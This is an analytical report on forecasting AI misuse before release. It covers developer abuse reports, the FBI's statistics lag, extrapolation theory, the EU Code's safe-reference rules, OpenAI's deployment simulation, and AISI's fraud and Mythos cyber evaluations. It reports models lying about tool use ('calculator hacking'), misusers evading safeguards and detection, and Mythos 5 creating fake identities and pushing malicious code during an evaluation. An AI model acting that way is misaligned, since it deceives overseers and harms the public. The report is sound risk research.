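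One of the fraud cases shows that a developer can count misuse before victims report it. A Chinese app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them, but advertised the service as fully human. About three in four profiles were AI personas. The studio also hired real people for video calls and other tasks Claude couldn't do, which made the apps seem authentic. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 personas, which had sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 people. Few of those people could have reported the fraud, because they couldn't tell which matches were real. But a developer's records cover messages and accounts rather than harm. The count of users doesn't distinguish someone who chatted for five minutes from someone who spent a month's wages, and Anthropic gives no total for the money they lost.

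This source is fast, but it contains almost no misuse of the newest models. The people in Anthropic's cases used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious use of Fable or Mythos except one case of illicit distillation, which means secretly collecting a model's answers in bulk to train another model on them. If slow paperwork were the only problem with crime statistics, a source this fast should contain more such cases. At least four things could explain why it doesn't.

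The models may be too new for criminals to have taken them up. Fable 5 was on the market by mid-June, but the government's order withdrew it for the rest of that month, part of the "checkered history" described in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026). That left criminals little more than two months to use it before the period ended. Some of the cases, such as a hacking campaign against European political parties in the spring, probably took place before Fable was available. But Opus 5, also a 2026 model, does appear in the cases. A customer of an unauthorised reseller used it to draft an entire grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. So newness can't be the whole explanation, unless people take up Fable more slowly than Opus.

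**Restricted access** is the simplest explanation for the lack of Mythos cases, since Anthropic does not offer the model to the public. Criminals have shown interest in restricted models. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking extortionist who had attacked hotel-booking and financial companies, then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The attacker stole access keys from one AI vendor and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, but none worked. Restricted access can't explain the lack of Fable cases, except during the suspension in June.

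**Safeguards.** The distillation case is direct evidence for this explanation. Researchers at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to extract Fable's hacking abilities but gave up because the safeguards were spoiling the results. They switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, which they explicitly considered less well guarded. Similarly, a researcher planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals did all of the work on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. The company's filters blocked such work on its stronger models.

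Safeguards explain less about fraud. The instructions for the dating personas looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled, even with users who mentioned serious illness. The strong safeguards Anthropic advertises for Fable concern cybersecurity and biology, and it isn't obvious that they would have stopped this. Cost may be a better explanation, because somebody who needs millions of short flirtatious messages has little reason to pay for the most capable model.

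Anthropic may have missed some misuse. One online platform gave dozens of life scientists in unsupported countries access to Claude through an arrangement in which no provider stored the conversations. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator was back within days, and the scientists kept using the models through partners that stored no data. Some attackers used stolen access keys, so their activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. Weapons developers in Yemen split their project across many sessions so that no single session showed what they were building. How much a company finds also depends on how hard it looks. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 separate research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

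These explanations imply different forecasts for the next release. If newness is the main reason, misuse of Fable will show up in later reports, and its absence so far is not reassuring. If restricted access is the reason, the good record of Mythos would not carry over to a general release. If safeguards are the reason, a developer could be more reassured, provided the next model's safeguards are at least as good relative to its abilities. If Anthropic has missed a lot of misuse, the harm may already be happening.

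The evidence seems strongest for restricted access with Mythos, and for safeguards with Fable's cyber and biological abilities. But the evidence for Fable's safeguards rests on a handful of people whom Anthropic caught, and the company has an interest in concluding that its safeguards work. Newness and missed detection are hard to rule out for Fable, since either would lead a developer to find little in the first months.

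The clean record also may not reflect total harm, because people can turn to other models. The Zhipu researchers did so when Fable refused them, and the developer of the platform for life scientists sent a competitor's model the prompts that Claude would refuse. A company that counts misuse only on its own newest model would record each case as a success. In terms of the release's marginal effect, each would be a success only in that Fable had added nothing to what people could already do.

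### A harm that outsiders could count

If the evidence is public, outsiders can sometimes count a harm almost as quickly as the developer can. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X got Grok, xAI's chatbot, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images, which Grok posted publicly on X. Later in January, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days.

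The researchers didn't need complaints from victims, and they knew which AI system had made the images because Grok's own account had posted them. For most fraud, researchers do need victims to complain, and they can't be sure which AI system, if any, was used. A phishing email goes to one private inbox, and if it is well written, the recipient may never suspect that a model wrote it, let alone know which one.

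Even so, nobody could count the images until users had made them. Before then, xAI could only have forecast the harm from experience with other tools, such as open models. Kapoor and colleagues had judged in 2024 that those models added considerable risk of such imagery.

### Which delays could shrink

Suppose a fraudster starts using Astra in October 2026, a month after its release, and meets a victim online in November. The victim pays in January 2027, realises in April that the money is gone, and complains to the FBI in May. If the FBI keeps to its annual timetable, the complaint first appears in a published total in April 2028, nineteen months after the release. The last eleven of those months are the administrative delay between the complaint and its publication.

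This administrative part could be much shorter, because the FBI uses complaints long before it publishes them. In August 2025, for example, some house buyers reported wiring more than $449,000 to a fraudster posing as their attorneys. Staff at IC3 immediately asked for a freeze on the account, and the whole sum was still in it. Over the year they started 3,900 such cases and froze $679 million, or 58% of the money that criminals had tried to take. The centre receives almost 3,000 complaints a day and could publish provisional totals every month, as statistical offices do for prices and jobs. The early figures would need revising, since analysts correct losses and remove duplicates, but the FBI already warns that its annual statistics may change.

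If totals were published monthly with a one-month delay, the complaint in the example would enter the figures in June 2027, nine months after the release instead of nineteen. Faster publication cannot shorten the other eight months, in which the fraudster starts using the model and finds a victim, and the victim pays, notices the fraud and complains. Other measures could shorten some of that time. Banks could warn customers sooner, for instance, or developers could share what they see, as Anthropic did with the other AI companies whose models the dating studio had used. Rules requiring companies to report incidents might also help.

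But none of this would have given OpenAI any figures on harm from Astra by September 3, 2026, because the release decision comes before the first step in the chain. Faster statistics would give the decision-maker newer figures about older models. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, the FBI's latest annual figures covered a year in which no member of the public used a Fable model. Monthly figures could have included complaints from September, when Fable 5 had been back on the market for two months. Their usefulness to Anthropic would have depended on how closely Fable 5.2 resembled Fable 5 in its abilities and in what criminals could do with it.

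## How well earlier models predict the next one

Before releasing Fable 5.2, Anthropic couldn't compare how criminals used it with how they used Fable 5. Using figures about the older model to predict misuse of the new one is extrapolation, which means using data from other cases to draw conclusions about one that has none. Toxicologists extrapolate when they test a chemical on rats to learn how it affects people. *Across the Boundaries*, a 2008 book by the philosopher Daniel Steel, examines how they can justify this.

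### The extrapolator's circle

The simplest approach, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that a finding carries over unless there is a particular reason to doubt it. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott notes that ignorance oddly makes this inference look better, because researchers who know less about either case can name fewer differences between them. By this standard, a developer that had hardly tested its new model would have the strongest grounds for assuming that it behaved like the old one.

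It would be better to show that the two cases are alike in the respects that matter. But to show this for rats and people, researchers would seem to need to know already what the chemical does in people, and then they wouldn't need the rats. Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. OpenAI faced the same problem with Astra. To prove that last year's fraud figures applied to Astra, the company would apparently have had to know how fraudsters were going to use it, and then it wouldn't have needed the figures.

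Steel's solution, which he calls comparative process tracing, is to compare only the steps between cause and effect where a difference is likely and would change the result. His main example is aflatoxins, poisons that cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins also get more cancer, but that correlation could have another cause, and testing the poisons on people would be unethical. Researchers instead compared how the three species break the poison down. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second, mice made the poison harmless very effectively, while rats and humans did not. The poison also caused the same kind of mutation in living rats as in human cells in a dish. Researchers could therefore conclude that rats were the better guide to humans without tracing every step from poison to tumour in a person.

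The same method works for fraud. Suppose a developer has good figures on cryptocurrency investment scams from the time of its previous model. The last steps, taking the payments and moving the money out of reach, depend mostly on banks and cryptocurrency exchanges, so a new language model probably changes them little. The long, friendly conversation that comes first is also unlikely to change much, because older models already write millions of fluent, affectionate messages, as they did for the Chinese dating-app studio that Anthropic caught.

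The studio had to hire people for video calls because Claude couldn't make them. If the new model can hold a convincing video call, those staff are no longer needed, and the old figures are probably too low. Otherwise, the figures remain a reasonable guide, at least for this kind of fraud. The developer can test this ability before release, without waiting for anyone to be defrauded.

Steel's method works best when researchers can observe a late step, because any earlier difference that matters will show up there. In a fraud, the late step is money leaving the victim's account. A developer can't observe that for an unreleased model, only the early steps. If the new model does no better than earlier models at any of these, victims will presumably receive much the same scam attempts as before. If it does better at one, the developer has reason to expect more fraud but still doesn't know how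 much more.

Trott mentions a similar result for aflatoxins. Human cells showed more of the relevant DNA damage than rat cells, so the effect in people might be at least as large as the effect in rats. But Trott adds that a sceptic could object that the human cells were in a dish and the rat cells were in living animals. A company's tests of a model also differ from a criminal's use of it.

An intervention can also change the system it acts on. Steel cites the anthropologist James Scott's account of a government irrigation project that let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year instead of one. Rich and poor both gained at first. But landowners now had to harvest one crop quickly to plant the next, so they began renting combine harvesters instead of hiring labourers. Labourers' wages declined, and so did the feasts and harvest bonuses that landowners had used to secure workers. Someone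 who understood the village perfectly before the project could still have made a bad forecast. A step-by-step comparison of two AI models would miss this kind of change. For example, if fraudsters could cheaply fake convincing video calls, banks and families might stop trusting video altogether, and fraudsters would then look for another method.

### When a regulator accepts an older model as evidence

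The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) uses this kind of comparison. Developers of the most advanced models can voluntarily follow the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter requires them to assess severe risks before putting a model on the market, but it relaxes some duties if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one, which the Code calls a safe reference model. Developers make the comparison separately for each risk, so a model might qualify for relaxed duties on biological weapons but not on cyberattacks.

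An older model can serve as the reference if its developer has assessed it fully, judged the risk acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office. A model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can also serve, without that assessment. Either way, the developer must know the reference model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

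1. The developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the harm could come about.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on the relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and small gains that don't materially add to the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference between the two, for instance in their abilities, tendencies or safeguards, that it could expect to increase the risk materially.

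The Code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires the benchmarks to cover both general abilities and those relevant to the particular risk. The developer must also leave enough margin for measurement errors and for anything it doesn't know about the reference model.

If the new model qualifies, the developer doesn't have to arrange independent outside testing before release or give outsiders free access for testing afterwards. It can also skip publishing summaries of its safety documents, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or do the work it skipped.

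The first and third conditions look rather like simple induction, since a developer that checks less carefully will know of fewer differences. The Code guards against this with the benchmarks, the safety margin and the requirement that the developer know the reference model well. The second condition is the real obstacle for a company's best new model, because companies usually release such models for their higher scores. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk about the rules, describes a case where the exemption helps. Suppose Anthropic trains Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, its small, medium and large models, at the same time. If Anthropic can show that Opus is safe, and it gives Sonnet similar safeguards, it can use the evidence on Opus in place of evidence on Sonnet.

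That is an inference from a stronger model to a weaker one. The developers of Mythos Preview and Astra had to infer in the opposite direction, where the exemption is hardly ever available. Under the Code, developers should still extrapolate from current trends in adoption and research when they identify risks. So they may use older models to argue that a new risk is coming, but seldom to argue that they can skip an assessment. Ordinary fraud isn't among the four risks the Code names, although its entry on the manipulation of large populations might cover fraud on a huge scale.

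### OpenAI's test of its own forecasts

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct evidence of how much worse a forecast gets when the models differ. The researchers, at OpenAI, tried to predict how often a new model would misbehave in ChatGPT. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Some were forbidden content, such as hate speech or help with a crime, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search.

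The baseline is the previous-rate forecast, which assumes that the new model will show each problem at the same rate as the model before it. Williams and colleagues compared this with a forecast from a simulation. They took real conversations with the old model, removed identifying details, and cut each conversation off after a message from the user. The new model then wrote the next reply. A grader model checked the reply for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies became the forecast. After the release, the same grader checked real conversations with the new model to test the forecast.

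The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, the subject of the main test. The team registered its first forecasts for that model on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The final forecasts were therefore blind, but came too late to inform the release decision.

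These are some of the results, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Previous rate (GPT-5.2) | Simulation's forecast | Actual rate (GPT-5.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

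The simulation came closer than the previous-rate forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but on average it was no better. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in either direction, and in only 3 of the 9 where the rate changed less. The previous rate was therefore a poor guide when the new model behaved differently from the old one.

Nobody knows before a release which rates will change. A developer could trust the simulation only where it differs from the old rate by a factor of at least 1.5. In the published figures, the two differed by that much in eight categories, and the simulation was closer to the true rate in four of them. The simulation did better at the easier task of predicting whether a given type of forbidden content would become more or less common. By comparing the simulated rates of successive models, Williams and colleagues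 predicted this correctly in 20 of 27 cases over three releases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 16.

The simulation's worst error was on "calculator hacking", the team's term for when the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The actual rate was 21 times the simulation's forecast and about three times the forecast based on the previous rate.

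To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in the simulator on real user conversations with GPT-5.4, so any remaining gap between the simulated and actual rates had to come from the simulator. The simulator caused most of the largest errors, and with a perfect simulator the biggest would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspected a mismatch in the software used to generate the replies, which it has since fixed. The result supports extrapolating from earlier models, because what people had asked GPT-5.2 was a fair guide to what they would ask its successor a few months later.

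Predictions based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were still somewhat useful, but their average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for predictions based on newer conversations. Age may not be the only reason for the larger error, because WildChat users, who shared their chats in return for free access, may differ from ordinary ChatGPT users.

Behaviour also changes between releases. In the typical category, the rate varied more during one model's time on the market than from one model to the next, although the reverse was true for the most changeable categories. OpenAI adjusted its models' instructions during these periods, which may explain part of the variation. An earlier model's rate is therefore somewhat imprecise even before anyone extrapolates from it.

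Calculator hacking is the one case that tests whether the method can find a problem nobody had thought to look for. It first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new misbehaviour the team knew of in ChatGPT over the whole period. Williams and colleagues later found it by running an automated search over simulated GPT-5.1 replies, so OpenAI could have known about it before the release. A previous-rate forecast could not have helped, because nobody had measured the rate of a behaviour that had not yet been identified. But this is a single success, achieved in hindsight, with a fairly common behaviour.

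For GPT-5.4, the team predicted that no new misbehaviour would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies, and a search of the real conversations found none. A problem just under that limit would still occur more than 28,000 times a day on a service that sent a billion replies daily. The search also relies on the assumption that the automated audit notices any new behaviour with at least ten examples in the sample. A simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing at least one case of a behaviour that occurs once in 10 million.

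Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about sudden jumps in what models can do. The four models they studied were closely related, and such jumps do happen. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview's gains to be above the trend of its earlier models, in a passage quoted in *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the system card. Simulation is also harder for models that act on their own, as they do in many cyberattacks, because running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage the developer wants to forecast. For OpenAI's internal coding work, the team had another model imitate the systems' responses. With enough information about the original session, the imitations were so realistic that a third model could hardly tell them from real sessions.

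Most importantly, the study measured how a model behaves, not what criminals do with it. The nearest category to fraud is help with non-violent crime, where the forecast of 12.0 cases per 100,000 replies was close to the actual 11.4. Nobody can work out the number of victims from this rate, because each reply might have helped an idle teenager or a professional gang, and because the same rate would mean twice as many harmful replies if use of the product doubled.

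The sample also leaves out much of the traffic in which serious criminals might appear: temporary chats, chats from people who don't let OpenAI train on their data, and all use of the models through people's own software. The grader checked only the last reply for visible misbehaviour. The dating studio's chats would probably have passed, because each message looked like harmless role-play.

### A year of misuse at Anthropic

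Better evidence on criminals comes from the accounts that developers ban. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched each user's actions against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques, and gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100. The score was based on how threatening the person seemed, how much the model had contributed, and how much harm had followed or could have followed.

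The share of users scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. A forecast in September 2025 that the rate would stay the same would have been too low by a factor of 1.7.

The median user had the model help with 16 techniques in both halves of the year, and the most popular techniques hardly changed. But use shifted toward what people do once they are inside a network. Use of the model for phishing fell by 8.6%, while its use for finding out which accounts exist on a compromised system rose by 8.9%. The users with the highest scores tended to be those who had the model help them move between computers inside a victim's network. Only 54 of the 832 users did this, but their average score was 56, against 47 for all users.

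Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase. If Anthropic got better at spotting dangerous users in the second half, their share of the bans would rise even if hackers as a whole had not changed. The team also selected the 832 accounts from those whose activity it knew in enough detail. The study therefore can't establish how fast AI-assisted hacking is growing overall, and its score measures how worrying a case looks rather than how much damage it did. But the shift towards work inside networks is consistent with a real change in misuse, and it happened within a year, less time than the FBI takes to collect and publish an annual figure.

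The most dangerous user in the study, which scored the full 100 points, was the group behind the suspected state-sponsored campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025. It would have been easy to overlook in the old categories because it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. Unlike them, it had connected Claude to ordinary hacking tools and let the model run long stretches of the attack by itself. ATT&CK had no entry for that, so a forecaster extrapolating from counts of known techniques would have had no count to use. Forecasts based on previous rates have the same problem with a new misbehaviour.

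### Three past forecasts

OpenAI made an early forecast of this kind with GPT-2, a model that wrote passable paragraphs. The company announced it in February 2019 but held back the full version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in stages, and the full one in November. The feared harm did not follow. Mowshowitz calls GPT-2 harmless in retrospect, but he thinks the concern was highly reasonable at the time, because OpenAI didn't know what the model could do or how text on demand would affect the world.

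The delay can't explain the good outcome, since the full model was freely available from November and still caused no known disaster. OpenAI seems to have correctly predicted how language models would be misused, but to have been wrong about which model would be good enough. The dating studio's automated messages are the sort of thing people worried about in 2019, but they came seven years later from far better models. Today's developers can correct their forecasts using the record of how earlier models were misused, which OpenAI didn't have in 2019. They would be unwise to conclude from GPT-2 that caution about a new model is always premature.

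Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had more evidence to work from in January 2024, when it published an assessment of the next two years. It expected AI to make attacks more damaging and to help inexperienced criminals break in and gather information, which would probably add to the threat from ransomware. It thought more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025. According to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird, AI would help intruders move around inside networks mainly by making existing techniques more efficient. The agency's head, Lindy Cameron, called the use of AI in attacks "evolutionary not revolutionary" in a statement quoted in TechRepublic's *UK Study*.

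The NCSC's forecast held up well overall. Later in 2024 the agency reported that criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of their attacks. The forecast also fits Mandiant's account of 2025, in which ordinary failures still explained most successful break-ins. The NCSC had thought advanced uses unlikely before a certain date, and Anthropic did not expose the suspected state-sponsored campaign until after that date, in November 2025.

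The NCSC's forecast was weakest on which attackers would be able to do what. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, as reproduced by Payments Industry Intelligence, expected sophisticated uses to remain limited to attackers with good training data, a lot of expertise and plenty of resources. But from about September 2025, Guru and colleagues saw more users of low and middling skill using models in live operations. Across their whole sample, technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score. The forecast was probably wrong because attackers could use commercial models and didn't need their own training data. Even the state-backed group combined Claude with freely available tools. The NCSC's next assessment, which looks ahead to 2027, considers it highly likely that a wider range of attackers will gain access to AI tools for breaking into systems.

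The 2024 forecast was also easy to get right. It concerned crimes that already existed, over a short period, and it predicted an increase without saying how large. The agency could have claimed success whether AI had raised the number of attacks by 2% or by 200%, but a developer deciding whether to release a model would need to know the size of the increase.

The third forecast was that AI-made disinformation would disrupt the 2024 elections. The NCSC's version was mild. In its 2023 annual review, as summarised by the security company NCC Group, the agency expected advances in AI to enhance existing kinds of disinformation at the next British general election. Many commentators went further and predicted large numbers of convincing fakes that could decide results.

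AI-made fakes did appear in 2024. In January, for example, voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the primary. But although Britain, the United States, India and many other countries held elections that year, there was no clear case of AI-made content deciding a national result. This roughly matches the mild forecast and seems to contradict the dramatic one.

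The best explanation is probably that AI mainly improved a step that was already easy. A propagandist has to make a fake, get it in front of people, convince them it is real and change how they vote. Anybody could already mislead people by putting a false caption on a real photograph, and AI helped much less with the later steps. People who predicted the fakes' political effect from their quality assumed that progress on the first step would carry over to the rest. However, the effect is hard to measure. A fake that moved half a per cent of voters could matter in a close race, and researchers would struggle to detect the shift.

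## What tests before release show about fraud, cyberattack and biological harm

A developer can examine what an unreleased model produces but has to guess what people will do with it, just as people had to guess when they predicted that AI fakes would swing elections. Most tests, including OpenAI's simulated conversations, cover only one or two of the steps between what a model can do and the harm somebody suffers.

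### From capability to harm

Before a model's help with a crime leads to additional harm, four things have to be true:

1. Capability: the model can make the crime easier than a search engine or an older model would.
2. Access: a criminal can get that help, despite the safeguards and any limits on who may use the model.
3. Use: criminals actually put the help to work, and enough of them do so to matter.
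4. Failed defences: the spam filters, banks, software updates, laboratory suppliers and wary victims in the criminal's way don't stop the attempt.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 fraudsters want help from a new model that is able to give it. A fifth get past the safeguards, half of those use the help in scams, and each scammer who does so finds two extra victims a year. That makes 10,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 2 = 2,000 extra victims a year. If better safeguards let only a tenth through, the number falls to 1,000. The developer can estimate the share who get through by attacking its own safeguards, but it has no comparable way to find out before release how many fraudsters will try to use the model or how many victims each will find.

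Tests before release are better at ruling harm out than at establishing it, because the numbers for the four links multiply. A model that can't help at all adds no harm, whatever the other three numbers are, but the extra harm from a model that can help could still be anything from zero to a disaster.

### Help with fraud

Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, measured how much language models help would-be fraudsters. The researchers work at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They studied romance scams, identity theft, and scams in which the criminal poses as a chief executive and tells an employee to transfer money. They divided each crime into six stages, from planning to scaling up. Police and policy officials who knew about fraud checked that the scenarios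 were realistic.

The researchers made two fixed requests at each stage, so a full conversation had twelve requests. In some conversations they stated the criminal purpose openly, and in others they gave an innocent one. Another model then graded each reply from 1 to 6. On the scale for usable material, a refusal scored 1, generic information scored 2, something a criminal could use immediately scored 4, and a tool that does the job almost by itself scored 6.

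In 20,088 evaluations of 14 models, 88.5% of replies scored 2 or lower for usable material, and 5.6% scored 4 or higher. On a second scale, 67.5% of replies contained no better information than a basic web search would turn up.

Two of the models were open models that someone had trained further so they wouldn't refuse requests. They gave much more help, scoring 4 or higher for usable material in 22.5% of cases. One of them, a version of Meta's small Llama 3.1 model, had the highest predicted score, 3.26, when the requests sounded innocent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far more capable model, had the lowest, 1.45. The scores therefore mostly reflect whether a model refused, which is part of the access link. They give little idea of what a criminal could do with a more capable model that didn't refuse.

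The safeguards worked less well when requests sounded innocent, which raised the average score for usable material by 0.86 points. Simple general-purpose attempts to switch off the safeguards made no measurable difference. Mai and colleagues expect more sophisticated attempts to work better, but did not try them.

The test also leaves gaps in the capability link. Nobody did the same tasks with only a search engine, so the comparison with web search rests on experts' judgement. The researchers tested only text, although much of the reported AI-related fraud involves fake images and video. They also tested the model as an adviser, whereas the Chinese dating-app studio that Anthropic caught used Claude to write millions of messages, none of which had to contain criminal expertise.

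Mai and colleagues did not measure victims or losces, but they cite an experiment by Heiding and Lermen that came closer to measuring harm, in which phishing emails written by AI deceived 11% of elderly volunteers. This shows that defences failed, at least among volunteers. Calculating the marginal effect would also require knowing how many of the same people would have fallen for an email written by a person.

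All 14 models were already public, but a developer could run the same test on a new model before releasing it. The developer could not rely on earlier models' scores, because newer and larger models did not consistently score higher or lower. A low score would be a good reason to expect little additional fraud from the model's written advice, as long as its safeguards hold.

### The tests of Claude Mythos Preview

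In April 2026 Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because of what the model had done in tests. No criminal was known to have used it, so there were no harm statistics. Anthropic instead gave it to roughly 50 organisations, according to *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier. They were to use it to find and repair flaws in important software, under a staged-access programme called Project Glasswing.

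The most quoted result comes from a test in which Anthropic gave two models the same known flaws in the Firefox web browser and asked them to build exploits, programs that use a flaw to take control of the software. The older Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview 181 times, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days*. These were 181 successful runs of one test, not 181 different ways into Firefox, although *Mythos and Cybersecurity* describes them as 181 usable attacks. In a more formal version described by Anthropic, almost every success used the same two flaws, which Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had already fixed. That version also left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that limits the damage when an attack succeeds. When Anthropic removed the two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models.

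Tests outside the company produced similar results. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which would require about 20 hours for a human expert. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

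AISI later repeated the test with a newer version of Mythos Preview, the one Anthropic's partners received. That version took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder. Developers keep training a model while others test it, so even a direct test can require some extrapolation to the released version. Here, the earlier results understated how dangerous the released version was.

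These tests covered the capability link very thoroughly. They also covered a little of the defences link, since the flaws were in real software that people relied on. But AISI's network had no active defenders and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. In another outside tester's trials, Mythos Preview found no new way out of a properly configured, fully updated sandbox. Nobody tested whether criminals could get access to the model, or what they would do with it.

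Anthropic also had few tests left that could rule out harm. Mythos Preview solved all 35 exercises that the company used from Cybench, a standard set of hacking challenges, in every attempt. Once a model gets full marks, the test can't show how far the model exceeds the level the test was built to detect.

### The dispute over the danger

Some critics argued that Mythos Preview's abilities weren't new. *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* describes an experiment in which all eight existing models tested found a flaw Mythos Preview had found. The maintainers of curl, heavily audited software for transferring data, had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools.

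Others accepted that the model was better but doubted it would lead to many more attacks. Reuters' *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) quotes Isaac Evans, head of the security company Semgrep, who called Mythos a real technical advance but said the alarm did not reflect what people know about how such abilities carry over into practice. A researcher with early access said defenders could already find more flaws than they could handle, and that the hard part was checking and fixing them. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official, said most threats still involved no AI and ransomware gangs could already complete an attack in under an hour.

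A third complaint was about motives. Schneier called the announcement "very much a PR play" in a post quoted in Security Point Break's *Bruce Schneier Pushes Back on Claude Mythos Cyber Hype* (2026). *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the announcement to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019. A company can gain publicity by calling its product too dangerous to sell, but it also gives up sales. A commercial motive also wouldn't make AISI's results wrong.

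*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, settles part of the dispute by separating finding flaws from exploiting them. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, into one score. On that score, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations in May 2026 was 262% above its 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to look for them. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding.

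The critics were therefore largely right about finding flaws but wrong about exploiting them, which had worried Anthropic most. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine these into a complete one.

When overworked defenders are slow to repair flaws, somebody who can write exploits quickly also has more time to use them. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that much real harm comes from publicly known flaws that many people have not yet patched. Attackers can study the patch to learn where the flaw is. A model could therefore add to the harm without discovering any new flaws.

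But a seven-month lead also limits how much harm a general release in April could have added. If other developers had stayed on the trend, they would have caught up by about November 2026, so the release would mainly have brought forward attacks that would have happened anyway. That could still have done a lot of damage, since defenders would have had less time to prepare, but the added harm would have been smaller than you would expect from the test scores alone.

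### What has happened since

Only selected organisations had the model when Reuters reported on May 20 that the fears looked overstated "a month after its release", so the absence of a crime wave by then was weak evidence of what criminals would have done with it. Reuters also mentioned a case that Google had announced on May 11, the first known case of a major cybercrime group using AI to discover a previously unknown software flaw. The group planned to exploit the flaw on a large scale. Criminals evidently wanted this sort of help and were already getting some of it elsewhere.

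On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that send questions about cybersecurity and biology to the weaker Opus 4.8 (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Mythos 5, which lacks some of these safeguards, again went only to selected organisations.

In July, during an evaluation by AISI, a model of this class, Mythos 5, created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, a website where programmers share software. Anthropic called the behaviour severe, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026). No criminal took part, so the incident doesn't confirm the forecast that criminals would misuse the model. It is closer to a loss of control, and it affected the outside world because AISI was testing the model for danger.

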